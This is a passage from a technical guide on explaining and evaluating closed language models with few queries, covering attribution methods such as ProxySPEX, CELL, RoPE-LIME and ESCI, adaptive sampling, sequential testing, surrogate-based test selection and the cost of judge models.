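For a single segment, $-2F$ is the average rate when the segment is present minus the average when it is absent. For a pair, $4F$ is the average amount by which their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. A negative value means that the segments are at least partly redundant, and a positive value means that they reinforce each other. For "pregnant" and "22 weeks", $4F$ is −30 points, the average of a 60-point overlap when the prompt mentions burning and no overlap when it doesn't.

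An earlier method from the same group, SPEX, relied on most of these coefficients being close to zero. It could handle about 1,000 segments, but finding interactions of up to five segments among 100 took about 20,000 requests. ProxySPEX also uses the tendency of interactions to be hierarchical, meaning that if three segments interact strongly, pairs of them usually do too. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. When they dropped one segment from one of the strongest interactions, the smaller group was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time.

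The method has four steps:

1. Sample masks at random, with every combination of segments equally likely.
2. Query the target model with each masked prompt and record its score.
3. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
4. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest.

Trees suit hierarchical interactions because they split the data one segment at a time. A tree might first split on whether the prompt mentions burning and then, only if it does, on whether it mentions pregnancy. The last step needs no queries, since the coefficients follow exactly from the trees' predictions. About 200 coefficients were enough for the film reviews and captions.

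Butler and colleagues use $\alpha\,n\log_2 n$ masks, and they tested values of $\alpha$ from 2 to 8. The rule is a heuristic based on results from signal processing, which don't strictly apply here. The table shows the number of masks for two prompts and the number of queries if the analyst samples five replies to each mask.

| Segments | All combinations | Masks, α = 2 | Masks, α = 8 | Queries, α = 2 | Queries, α = 8 |
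|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16,384 | 107 | 426 | about 530 | about 2,130 |
| 26 | 67,108,864 | 244 | 978 | about 1,220 | about 4,890 |

They measured faithfulness by how well the surrogate predicted the model's output on 1,000 new masks per input. The score, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the output that the surrogate predicts. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

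Across film reviews, two question-answering datasets and captioned images, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, a regression that adds up separate scores and sets the small ones to zero. As the number of masks grew, ProxySPEX kept improving after LASSO had stopped. ProxySPEX also matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the requests. Removing the segments ProxySPEX ranked highest changed the output over 20% more than removing LASSO's choices did.

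Butler and colleagues cite earlier results in which SHAP had an $R^2$ below zero, worse than guessing the average. But the test favours methods that fit all masks equally, and Shapley values divide credit for the full prompt. They aren't meant to predict the output of a prompt with half its text missing.

ProxySPEX does less well when interactions aren't hierarchical. In one simulation, the output depended on ten groups of five segments, with no effects from single segments or smaller groups, and the trees performed poorly. Something similar could happen with a real prompt. If a model asks for clarification when exactly one of two instructions is present, each instruction may have no effect on average, in which case splitting on either one first wouldn't improve a tree's predictions.

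### When the model returns only text

For the comparisons above, Butler and colleagues ran the models themselves. They used the classifier's logit for "positive" for film reviews and a contrastive score of how well the picture and caption match for images. For question answering, they used perplexity, which measures how unlikely the model's original answer is once part of the prompt is missing. Each of these scores takes one run per mask and has no sampling noise, unlike a score from counting replies.

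Probabilities also allow a gentler alternative to deletion. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a token by comparing the probability of the reply given the full prompt with its probability when that token is unknown:

$$A_\mu = \log\frac{\Pr(\text{reply}\mid\text{prompt})}{\Pr(\text{reply}\mid\text{prompt with token }\mu\text{ unknown})}.$$

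The second probability is an average over every token that could stand in that position, weighted by how well each token fits the rest of the prompt, so the prompt never has a gap. Closed APIs don't provide the probabilities this requires.

If the model returns only text, each reply to a masked prompt shows only whether the behaviour occurred. Estimating the behaviour's rate from five replies per mask gives a standard error of up to 22 percentage points. This noise makes even a good surrogate look unfaithful. If the true rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 30 points across masks, a surrogate that predicts every true rate exactly would have an $R^2$ of only 0.74 against rates measured from five replies each.

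*ProxySPEX* does not show that 530 queries are enough under these conditions. To fit the surrogate, the analyst may do better with 530 different masks and one reply to each, for the same reason that Miller recommends more prompts over more replies per prompt. Repeated replies are more useful for the masks the analyst holds back to check the surrogate.

A judge model adds further noise, because it has to score hundreds of replies to incomplete prompts. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids this when dividing credit for an AI search engine's answer among its sources. It breaks the existing answer into key points, has a model rate how well each source supports each point, and calculates Shapley values from those ratings. This replaces regenerating the answer for every combination of sources and having a judge score each one. The paper found that this made the attributions more stable. However, the ratings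 measure only support, and a source can support an answer that the model would have given without it.

### Searching for one edit that changes the reply

An analyst who only wants to know how to get a different reply doesn't need a score for every segment. *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024), from IBM Research, presents CELL, a method that looks for one small edit that changes the reply. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B replies to a prompt about "right-wing conservatism" that political trends are complex. Shortening the phrase to "conservatism" produces the opposite answer.

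If $x_0$ is the original prompt and $M(x)$ is the model's reply to prompt $x$, the task is to

$$\text{minimise } f(x_0, x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad g\bigl(x_0, M(x_0), M(x)\bigr) \ge \delta.$$

Here $f$ counts the replacements needed to turn $x_0$ into $x$, $g$ scores how much the new reply differs from the old one in the respect the analyst cares about, and $\delta$ is the threshold for success. The algorithms look for a small edit but may not find the smallest.

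The analyst chooses $g$. Luss and colleagues tried three versions:

- Preference uses a model trained to predict which of two replies people would find more helpful, and measures how far the new reply falls behind the original.
- Contradiction uses a model that estimates the probability that one text contradicts another. It subtracts the probability that the original reply contradicts itself, which should be close to zero.
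- The score for summaries rewards a similar prompt and a different reply, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. It measures similarity by word overlap.

The program edits a prompt by blanking out a substring of one or more words and having a small language model, T5-large, fill the gap. The simpler variant, m-CELL, tries this on every substring, keeps the edit with the highest score, and repeats this on the remaining substrings until an edit passes the threshold. A prompt with $n$ substrings can take up to $n(n+1)/2$ queries, which is 105 for 14 substrings and 351 for 26.

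CELL limits the search to a budget of $B$ queries. It starts from several edited prompts, called seeds. Some are new edits of the original, and others build on edits from earlier rounds. CELL tries a few variants of each seed, keeps the best half of the seeds, and tries more variants of those. For $B = 100$, the published formulas (using natural logarithms) give four seeds with two variants each, then the best two with five variants each. CELL repeats this process with more seeds until an edit passes the threshold or the budget runs out, then returns the best edit found.

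Luss and colleagues tested both variants on 500 prompts about moral questions. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B. The success rate is the share of prompts for which the search passed the threshold. The edit size is the number of word changes divided by the length of the original prompt.

| Goal | Words per substring | Success, m-CELL | Success, CELL | Edit size, m-CELL | Edit size, CELL |
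|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less helpful reply | 1 | 88% | 88% | 13% | 17% |
| Less helpful reply | 2 | 89% | 95% | 17% | 22% |
| Less helpful reply | 3 | 86% | 93% | 24% | 29% |
| Contradictory reply | 1 | 62% | 66% | 16% | 19% |
| Contradictory reply | 2 | 66% | 79% | 24% | 25% |
| Contradictory reply | 3 | 63% | 78% | 31% | 32% |

CELL usually succeeds more often than m-CELL but makes slightly larger edits. In tests on summarising news articles, m-CELL's query count was competitive with CELL's for short documents but much higher for long ones, even with a two-minute limit on each search. CELL's average query count levelled off as the documents grew longer.

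Both variants sample only one reply to each edited prompt, so some of their successes may be luck. If 5% of replies to the original prompt would contradict the first reply anyway, a search that makes 50 edits with no real effect would still find at least one contradiction 92% of the time. Consistent with this, when Luss and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B's temperature from 0.25 to 1.75, the share of CELL's edits that produced a contradiction rose from 75% to 84%. The rate for the comparison method, which asked a language model to write the edit in a single attempt, stayed between 12% and 15%. It may be lower partly because the method had only one chance to succeed.

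The edit that CELL returns is a hypothesis to test on new replies from the model. The replacement words also need checking, because T5-large may have changed more than the analyst intended.

### Moving the work to a surrogate

The methods described so far send every masked or edited prompt to the target model. An analyst can avoid most of those queries by using another model instead.

RoPE-LIME (Picov and Goru, February 2026) queries the closed model once, which in their tests was GPT-4o mini. A smaller open model, Qwen-8B, then reads many masked versions of the prompt and calculates how likely it would be to write GPT-4o mini's reply after each one. If masking a sentence makes the reply much less likely, the sentence gets a high score. Because the reply never changes and Qwen's probabilities are available, there is no sampling noise.

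The scores come from a weighted regression like LIME's. To measure how far each masked prompt is from the original, Picov and Goru use rotary positional embedding (RoPE), the way many models represent word order. They report the absolute value of each coefficient as a share of the total, so the scores show how much a segment matters but not whether it makes the reply more or less likely.

The RoPE-LIME paper compares its method with gSMILE, an earlier method that queries the closed model for every mask. The researchers labelled the five words they considered most influential in each of 50 exam questions, and gave both methods 60 masks. RoPE-LIME scored higher on both measures, though neither result is impressive. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its chosen words that are correct with the share of correct words it finds, was 0.51, compared with 0.37 for gSMILE. On AUROC, where random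 scores give 0.5, RoPE-LIME reached 0.56 and gSMILE 0.43.

Picov and Goru tested RoPE-LIME on questions about Wikipedia articles, where annotators had marked the sentences needed for the answer. Its F1 was 0.93 for contexts of two or three sentences and 0.46 for nine to eleven, compared with 0.85 and 0.27 for leave-one-out. They chose the best settings for each length on the same questions, which somewhat inflates RoPE-LIME's scores.

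Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a surrogate on the target model's own replies. Their system, ESCI, published in August 2026, has two parts. An energy-based model gives each pair of prompt and reply a single number, its energy, which should be low when the two belong together. It learns from 20,000 prompts and the target model's replies to them. For each real pair $(x_i, y_i)$, training minimises

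$$-\log\frac{h(x_i,y_i)}{h(x_i,y_i)+\sum h(x',y')}, \qquad h(x,y)=e^{-E(x,y)/\tau},$$

where $E$ is the energy, $\tau$ is a constant and the sum covers false pairs. Some false pairs combine the prompt with a reply by a person or another model, which teaches the surrogate the target model's style. Others combine part of one prompt with part of the reply to another, which teaches it which sentences go together.

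A second network, the interpreter, learns to pick out the prompt sentences behind any chosen sentence in the reply. Its training rewards it for selecting sentences that have low energy with the chosen sentence, leaving out those with high energy, and selecting few overall. Training both networks took about 30 hours on two modest graphics processors, after which an attribution needs no queries.

Whether this saves queries depends on how many prompts the analyst wants to explain. Rezaee and colleagues compare ESCI with a version of LIME that uses 1,000 queries per prompt, so LIME reaches the 20,000 queries used for training after 20 prompts. Leave-one-out on a 15-sentence prompt with five replies per version takes only 80 queries, so it reaches 20,000 after 250 such prompts. The surrogate is also trained for one target model and one type of task, so an analyst may have to retrain it when either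 changes.

### Do surrogates explain the target model?

RoPE-LIME's scores measure how Qwen would respond to a masked prompt, and ESCI's measure which sentences seem to belong together. Neither measures how the target model responds. This matters most for quirks of a single model, which analysts often want to find. For example, Gemma misread a function because its parameters were called min and max, and a surrogate without this weakness would probably give those names a low score.

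Picov and Goru compared the scores with human labels, so their results don't settle the question. People mark the words or sentences that ought to matter, but a model may respond to others. gSMILE may have done worse than RoPE-LIME because its scores are noisy, or because GPT-4o mini depends on words that the labellers didn't choose. To find out which, someone would have to remove the highest-scoring words and query GPT-4o mini again.

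Rezaee and colleagues ran this kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The prompts listed facts about a person and asked for a short biography. ESCI attributed one sentence of the biography to a subset of the facts. The target model then wrote a new biography from only those facts, and another from only the remaining facts. A separate model rated how strongly each new biography implied the original sentence, from 0 to 1. The table shows the first rating minus the second, so higher is better.

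| How the facts were selected | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME, using the target model's text | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| The target model's own opinion | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| At random | −0.244 | −0.283 |

ESCI clearly does better than chance, so it has learned something about which parts of a prompt the target model depends on. LIME does slightly better than ESCI on both models, as expected of a method that queries the target model directly. Gemma's own explanations also score higher than ESCI, although Rezaee and colleagues state that ESCI outperforms the target models' own explanations.

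The choice of measure also matters. When the researchers compared the sentences by meaning instead, ESCI scored only 0.023 on both models and LIME about 0.30. They attribute LIME's lead to word overlap, since the biographies often repeat the listed facts closely.

On Llama's biographies, Rezaee and colleagues checked how often ESCI's top fact also ranked in the top two under another method. It did so 71% of the time for simple string matching, which looks for facts that share words with the sentence, and 58% of the time for leave-one-out, which measured how much less probable the sentence became under Llama when each fact was removed. ESCI's choices thus resemble a search for related text more than a measurement of the model's sensitivity.

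For GPT-4o mini, a truly closed model, the main results compare ESCI with language models' ratings on everyday questions. ESCI's top sentence was among Gemini 2.5 Flash's highest-rated 75% of the time, and among GPT-4o mini's own 64% of the time. These figures may be less impressive than they look, because many of the questions are short. Most of the paper's sample questions have two to four sentences, and one has five. A random choice would be among the top two 67% of the time with three sentences and 40% with five.

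In one sample, a user asks why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and ends with "Explain like I'm five". For one sentence of the reply, ESCI gives this instruction a score of 0.82, while Gemini gives it 0.20 and OpenAI's model gives it zero. The analyst can settle the disagreement by removing the instruction and sampling GPT-4o mini again.

The same approach works for any attribution, whether it comes from a surrogate or a regression. The analyst collects 30 new replies to each of three prompts: the original, a version without the highest-scoring segments, and a version with only those segments. The three batches take 90 queries, however many segments the prompt has. If the behaviour rate falls in the second version, at least some of the highest-scoring segments matter. If the rate doesn't fall in the third, the low-scoring segments weren't needed. If it does, at least some of them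 matter too, and the analyst can restore them a few at a time to find out which.

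## Spending a limited number of queries well

Checking an attribution in a single prompt takes 90 queries, but a study that compares several edits across many prompts can take thousands. An analyst who counts the queries beforehand can see which part of the design uses the most.

### What a study costs

Suppose a study has $m$ prompts, $v$ versions of each (the original and its edits) and $K$ replies to each version. If one query costs $c$, and the evaluator scores each reply $J$ times at a price of $c_E$ per score, the total is

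$$C = m \times v \times K \times (c + J\,c_E).$$

Providers charge by the token, and output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens. Prices change often, so this example uses made-up round numbers. The target model costs 4 dollars per million input tokens and 20 dollars per million output tokens, and a smaller judge model costs 1 dollar and 5 dollars respectively.

The study uses 20 prompts of 6,000 tokens each, most of which is a policy document. Each prompt has an original and four edited versions, and sampling 20 replies to each version takes 2,000 queries in total. Each query costs 2.4 cents for the input and 1 cent for a 500-token reply. The judge reads 1,000 tokens and writes 100 per reply, which adds 0.15 cents. The total is $71, of which $48 is for input, mostly the same documents sent repeatedly.

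Prompt caching reduces the input cost. As a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate values for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. The provider can store these values and reuse them for any request that begins with exactly the same tokens. After an edit, the model has to reprocess the prompt from the first changed token onward, so the later the edit comes, the more of the stored values can be reused.

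With batch processing, the analyst submits many requests together and pays less for all of them, because the provider can run them when it has spare capacity.

The table assumes that storing input costs 25% more than ordinary input, that reading it back costs a tenth as much, and that batching halves every price. It compares the study above with one that sends 2,000 versions of a single prompt once each, as a masking study might.

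| Cost in dollars | Full price | Batch | Caching, edits in the first sentence | Caching, edits in the last 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 versions, 20 replies each | 71 | 35.50 | 31 | 29 |
| 2,000 versions, one reply each | 71 | 35.50 | 71 | 31 |

In the first study, the position of the edit hardly matters, because 19 of every 20 queries repeat an earlier prompt word for word. In the second, the position determines whether caching saves anything. Moving the policy document to the front would help, but the analyst would have to move it in the original prompt too, and the results would then apply to prompts that begin with the document.

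Stored values expire, often within minutes, and queries sent at the same moment can't reuse one another's computation. Caching also doesn't reduce the cost of output. If the model wrote another 3,000 tokens of reasoning in each reply, the first study would cost 191 dollars, and caching would save only about a fifth of that.

Discounted batch queries are poorly suited to interactive use because the results may take hours. An analyst who explores by hand uses each result to choose the next edit, so ten rounds that each run overnight take ten days. Batches suit queries that the analyst can write in advance. Putting the original and edited versions in the same batch helps guard against drift in the model's behavior.

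### Borrowing strength across prompts

Besides using discounts to lower the price of each query, evaluators can use a statistical model to reduce the number of queries. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents PromptEval, a method for measuring how much a model's accuracy depends on the wording of the instructions. The paper cites earlier work in which small changes to a prompt template, the standard text around each question, shifted some models' accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points.

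Testing every template on every question is expensive, so PromptEval tests a small share of the pairs and predicts the rest. If $Y_{ij}$ is 1 when the model answers question $j$ correctly under template $i$, the method in its simplest form assumes

$$\Pr(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ measures how well the template works and $\beta_j$ how hard the question is. This is the Rasch model, which exam boards use to separate the ability of a pupil from the difficulty of a question. Each result provides information about both a template and a question, and so about every other pair that includes either one.

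The estimated accuracy of a template over $n$ questions combines real results with predictions:

$$\hat S_i = \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(\sum_{j\ \text{tested}} Y_{ij} + \sum_{j\ \text{untested}} \hat p_{ij}\Bigr).$$

PromptEval chooses each pair by taking the template with the fewest tests so far and matching it with a question that has also had few tests and hasn't been tried with that template. This prevents some templates from getting many questions and others almost none. Fitting the model takes a few seconds on a laptop.

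On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Maia Polo and colleagues report accurate estimates of performance quantiles across 100 prompt templates, using only as many queries as two single-template evaluations. This covers 2% of the possible question-template pairs, so each question is paired with two templates on average. The median describes performance with a typical template. The 5% quantile shows roughly what a user who writes prompts badly can expect, and the 95% quantile shows roughly what an expert can achieve.

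For a what-if test, the templates can be 100 paraphrases of the original prompt, which are a stronger control than a single paraphrase. If the behaviour rate across paraphrases is 40% at the 5th percentile and 70% at the 95th, an edit that produces a rate of 65% is within the range that paraphrasing alone produces.

PromptEval works by assuming that a template shifts the log-odds of success by the same amount on every question. Suppose an edit raises the behaviour rate in one prompt from 50% to 80%, which multiplies the odds by four. For a second prompt with a rate of 10%, PromptEval would predict 31% after the edit without testing it. If the edit has no effect there, the prediction is 21 points too high. The method is therefore better suited to general changes of wording than to edits whose effect depends on the topic, such as adding "I'm a nurse" to questions about headaches and diets.

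Very sparse data also make the estimates unreliable. With 100 templates and 1,000 questions, the simple version has about 1,100 parameters to estimate from 2,000 results. Maia Polo and colleagues' method can reduce the number of parameters by predicting $\theta_i$ and $\beta_j$ from known features, such as an embedding of the template or the subject of the question. An analyst can check the assumptions by holding back some of the tested pairs and comparing their predicted results with the real ones.

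### Sending each query where it is most useful

Dividing queries evenly among prompts wastes queries on those whose result is already clear. If a behaviour appears in all of the first 15 replies to one prompt and in 7 of 15 replies to another, the analyst usually learns more by using the next query on the second prompt.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, turn this into a rule. They describe what is known about a prompt's behaviour rate with a Beta distribution, which gives a probability to every value between 0 and 1. If the distribution before testing (the prior) is $\mathrm{Beta}(a,b)$ and the behaviour appears in $r$ of $n$ replies, the distribution afterwards (the posterior) is

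$$\mathrm{Beta}(a+r,\; b+n-r).$$

The aim is to count how many prompts have a rate above some threshold. Let $\gamma_i$ be the posterior probability that the rate for prompt $i$ is at or below the threshold. The uncertainty in the count is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \sum_i \gamma_i(1-\gamma_i).$$

For each prompt, the program works out how much one more reply would reduce this variance on average, then queries the prompt with the largest expected reduction. It updates that prompt's posterior and repeats the calculation.

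This example uses a threshold of 50% and the prior $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$, which treats all rates as equally likely. Prompt A produced the behaviour in 5 of 5 replies, so the probability that its rate is at or below 50% is 1.6%. Prompt B produced it in 1 of 2, so the probability is 50%. Let a prompt's indicator be 1 if its rate is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. One more reply would reduce the variance of this indicator by 0.0004 on average for A and by 0.035 for B, so the next query goes to B.

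Kher and colleagues tested the rule on four benchmarks, drawing replies from a stored pool instead of calling the models each time. The table shows how many fewer queries the rule needed than an even allocation to reach the same accuracy. That accuracy is the level an even allocation reaches with 15 replies per prompt on the first two benchmarks and 50 on the others.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Threshold | Queries saved |
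|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA: questions that need a web search | 27 | 90% | 40% |
| ALFWorld: household tasks in a text simulation | 15 | 90% | 47% |
| MT-Bench: which of two models' answers a judge prefers | 80 | 75% | 48% |
| JailbreakBench: refusals of harmful requests | 100 | 95% | 0% |

The rule saved no queries on JailbreakBench because the model refused nearly every request almost every time. No prompt was more uncertain than the rest, and each needed many replies to establish that its refusal rate was above 95%. With thresholds of 80% or lower, the strong refusals became clear quickly, and the rule saved 54% to 84% of queries.

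These savings depend on how the researchers measured accuracy. They used closeness to the posterior from all the stored replies. By that measure, at ten replies per prompt, an even allocation had more than three times the error of the adaptive one on GAIA and ALFWorld. Against the raw rates in the stored replies, its error was only 11% larger on GAIA and 2% larger on ALFWorld, though the researchers point out that raw rates based on 20 replies are noisy themselves. Still, an analyst can count on adaptive allocation to reach the same answer as exhaustive sampling with fewer queries, but not necessarily to get much closer to the truth.

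The choice of prior matters most when there are few replies. On JailbreakBench, after an average of one query per prompt, the rule had sampled only 26% of the prompts, so the estimates for the rest came entirely from the prior. The prior can also strongly affect estimates for sampled prompts. Suppose a model refuses a request 5 times out of 5. The probability that its true refusal rate exceeds 95% is 26% under $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$, but 89% under $\mathrm{Beta}(0.1,0.1)$, which puts more weight on rates close to 0% or 100%. Kher and colleagues tried both of these priors and three in between. With an average of five replies per prompt, the choice changed the average error by 70 prompts out of 100 on JailbreakBench and by much less on the other three benchmarks. An analyst with a small budget should repeat the calculation with at least two priors and report each result.

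Comparing two versions of a prompt requires a change to the rule. If it runs separately on each version, the two receive different numbers of replies, and the estimate for the version with fewer replies depends more on the prior. To compare two models, Kher and colleagues use a joint rule that adds the expected reductions for both and then queries both on the same prompt. In a simulation with 50 prompts and 25 queries per model, the joint rule identified the better model 84% of the time, compared with 74% for an even allocation. The same rule could be used to compare the original and edited versions of a prompt.

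### Knowing when to stop

Miller's error bars, like most textbook tests, assume that the analyst fixes the number of replies in advance and checks the result once. Each additional check is another chance for random variation to produce a significant result. If an edit has no effect and the analyst tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14% with five evenly spaced checks and about 25% with 20. If the analyst keeps sampling until the result is significant, it eventually will be, even if the edit has no effect.

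If the analyst can plan when to check the results, the simplest remedy is to use a stricter threshold at each check. With five checks, a $p$-value threshold of about 0.016 at each one keeps the total false-alarm rate at 5%.

An e-value lets an analyst check the results repeatedly as they come in. It works like the winnings of a gambler who bets against the claim that the edit does nothing. The score starts at 1, and the analyst collects replies in pairs, one to the original prompt and one to the edited version. A pair counts only if exactly one of its replies shows the behaviour. The analyst multiplies the score by 1.6 if that reply came from the original prompt and by 0.4 if it came from the edited one. If the edit does nothing, the two outcomes are equally likely and the multipliers average 1, so the score is not expected to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in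 20, however often the analyst checks.

Seven pairs in a row that show a fall raise the score to $1.6^7 \approx 27$. With true rates like those in the randomNum test (87% and 3%), about 84% of pairs would show a fall, so the analyst could typically stop after eight or nine pairs, or about 17 queries instead of 60. The saving is smaller for weak effects, where the analyst often needs more replies with an e-value than with a single planned test. This bet detects only a fall. To detect a change in either direction, the analyst can keep a second score with the multipliers swapped and use the average of the two.

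The score remains valid even if the pairs come from different prompts and earlier results determine which prompt comes next. But a high score then means only that the edit has an effect in at least some of the prompts.

Kher and colleagues note that a Bayesian posterior can be interpreted the same way even when the data determine which query to run next. But stopping as soon as the posterior probability of an effect passes 95% doesn't limit false alarms to 5%.

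### Choosing prompts with a surrogate

Adaptive allocation requires some replies to each prompt before the analyst can identify which prompts are uncertain. The analyst can use a surrogate to pick informative prompts from the start, but these will not be typical, so any estimate of an average has to correct for how they were selected.

Suppose a company has 1,000 customer questions, and a surrogate flags 100 of them as likely to trigger a false refund promise. The target model makes the promise in 40% of its replies to the flagged questions and 1% of its replies to the others, an overall rate of 4.9%. The analyst sends the target model 100 queries from each group and finds about 40 promises in the first and 1 in the second. The raw rate is 41 in 200, or 20.5%, which is over four times the overall rate.

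Importance weights correct this. If each draw picks question $i$ with probability $q_i$ out of $N$ questions, its result gets the weight $1/(Nq_i)$. The flagged questions had nine times the usual chance of selection per question compared with the rest, so each of their results counts 0.2 and each of the others 1.8. The estimate is

$$\frac{40\times 0.2 + 1\times 1.8}{200} = 4.9\%.$$

It is also more precise, with a standard error of about 1.0 points, compared with 1.5 points for 200 questions drawn evenly. A poor surrogate would make the estimate noisier but would not bias it, as long as every question had a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

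In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) use weights of this kind, adjusted so that no item comes up twice. They want to estimate a model's average loss (a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) when correct answers are expensive to obtain. Their surrogate is a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and they favour items on which its predictions differ most from the target model's.

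Using a surrogate model to choose which items to test reduced the estimation error by 32% in the median case compared with random sampling, across four text-classification tasks with Llama 2 models as targets. The surrogate could be much smaller than the target, and it could choose items without the target's predictions, so an analyst testing a closed model would not have to query every item just to decide which ones to test. However, the loss used the target's answer probabilities, so the savings may be smaller if each query returns only text and a yes/no outcome.

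The method failed in one setting because of wrong labels. On a set of film reviews, the larger surrogate kept choosing items on which the target seemed badly wrong, but 75% of the 45 worst items in the pool were mislabeled. Removing the suspicious items solved the problem. In a what-if test, a judge model that makes confident mistakes could mislead the selection in the same way.

An analyst who runs a study once can't see how much the estimate would vary between runs. Berrada and colleagues estimate that variation by repeatedly resampling the weighted results. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error of the method 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels.

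*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds its surrogate from other models' results. If earlier models tended to fail questions 12 and 80 together, a failure by the new model on question 12 raises the predicted chance of failure on question 80. ProEval represents these correlations with a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every question. It averages the predictions over the whole benchmark and chooses the question to test that would most reduce the uncertainty in that average.

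ProEval's uncertainty depends on which questions it tests, not on the answers, so it can choose them all in advance and use batch discounts, unlike the rule from Kher and colleagues, which needs each result before choosing the next query.

The table gives the average error, in percentage points, in the estimated failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash after testing it on 1% of each benchmark. The last column is for a new benchmark with no earlier results, where ProEval can use only the similarity between questions.

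| Benchmark | Random sampling | ProEval with other models' results | ProEval on a new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| MMLU (professional law) | 6.3 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 6.2 | 1.1 | 13.4 |
| ToxicChat (harmful messages) | 6.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| DICES (safety of conversations) | 10.0 | 6.7 | 26.0 |

Huang and colleagues report that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples than its competitors to come within 1 percentage point of the true rate, and that it often needs only one or two. An estimate made after two queries comes almost entirely from other models' results, so it can be badly wrong if the target doesn't resemble those models. Choosing them blindly increased the error by up to 100 times. ProEval therefore groups models by their past results, uses only those in the target's group, and gives no estimate if the group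 has fewer than three models.

People often run what-if tests to find quirks that other models don't share, and ProEval's surrogate is weakest on those. The target model's own replies to earlier edits of the same prompts would be more relevant data, though Huang and colleagues did not test this.

### Found failures are not a failure rate

ProEval also has a mode that searches for failures instead of estimating an average. It picks questions that the surrogate predicts the model will fail, favoring those with the most uncertain predictions. It can also use another language model to write new questions based on the ones it picked.

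On StrategyQA, the search among existing questions found failures in 48% of its queries, compared with 17% for random choice. The random-choice figure estimates how often Gemini 2.5 Flash fails on that benchmark, while the higher figure measures how well the search works. On GSM8K, the search found failures in 30% of its queries, compared with 7% for random choice.

Importance weights can't turn the 48% into a failure rate. The search always picks the highest-scoring question, so the others have no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for their absence. When a language model writes the questions, nobody knows the probability of producing each one or how often users would ask it. The analyst can report the failures as examples and test edited versions to find the cause, but needs a separate sample of prompts with known selection probabilities to estimate how common the failures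 are.

### Paying for the judge

A judge model that samples its tokens may score the same reply differently each time. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, look at how to divide a fixed number of judge calls among many replies. If reply $i$ has received $n_i$ scores with a variance of $\sigma_i^2$, their rule gives the next call to the reply with the largest $\sigma_i^2/n_i$. From a budget of $B$ calls, each reply ends up with about

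$$n_i \approx B\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

The variances are unknown at first, so the practical version starts by scoring every reply equally often to estimate them.

Saha and colleagues tested their rule on 1,000 pairs of prompts and replies, with two judge models and four qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. They measured the largest error in any reply's average score. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness scores, 50,000 calls gave an error of 0.27 under their rule and 0.41 when split evenly, while 100,000 calls split evenly gave 0.29. They conclude that the method roughly halves the number of calls needed. Their results support this in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality. In the other four, 50,000 calls under their rule gave a larger error than 100,000 split evenly.

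The experiments also used far more calls than a typical what-if test would. The initial equal scoring alone took 20,164 calls, about 20 per reply. Saha and colleagues tuned the setting that controls the length of this phase on the same experiments, and with a poor setting the advantage had disappeared by 50,000 calls.

An analyst who wants a behaviour rate doesn't need a precise score for every reply, because errors in individual scores partly cancel out in the average. If the variance between replies is $\sigma_R^2$ and the judge's own variance is $\sigma_E^2$, the best number of scores per reply for a fixed budget is about

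$$J = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_R^2}\times\frac{c}{c_E}}.$$

In the example at the start, a query costs about 23 times as much as a score. If the judge's variance is a tenth of the variance between replies, $J$ is 1.5, so one or two scores are enough. More scores would average out the judge's inconsistency but would not correct a mistake it makes every time.

Finding such mistakes takes human labels, which can cost more than everything else. Saha and colleagues give example prices of 5 dollars for a human judgement and a cent or less for a judge model's. Labelling 100 replies would then cost 500 dollars, seven times the total cost of the 2,000 queries and their scores. Active testing may therefore be most useful here, since Berrada and colleagues designed it for expensive labels. The analyst can have people label mainly the replies on which repeated judge scores disagree, include some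 of the others at a known rate, and weight the results accordingly.

### Screen, focus, confirm

These methods suit different stages of a study. Suppose an analyst has 12 ideas for edits and 40 prompts.

1. **Screen.** Send the original and all 12 edits once for each prompt, which takes 520 queries. The order doesn't depend on the results, so they can go in a single batch. The estimated effect of each edit has a standard error of up to 11 points, which is enough to find large effects but not small ones. Keep the three edits with the largest changes.
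2. **Focus.** Spend about 600 queries on those three edits and fresh replies to the original. Work interactively, with caching, and send more queries to the prompts where the result is still unclear. Drop an edit once any remaining effect would be too small to matter. Use this stage to refine the hypothesis as well, for example by checking whether a paraphrase has the same effect.
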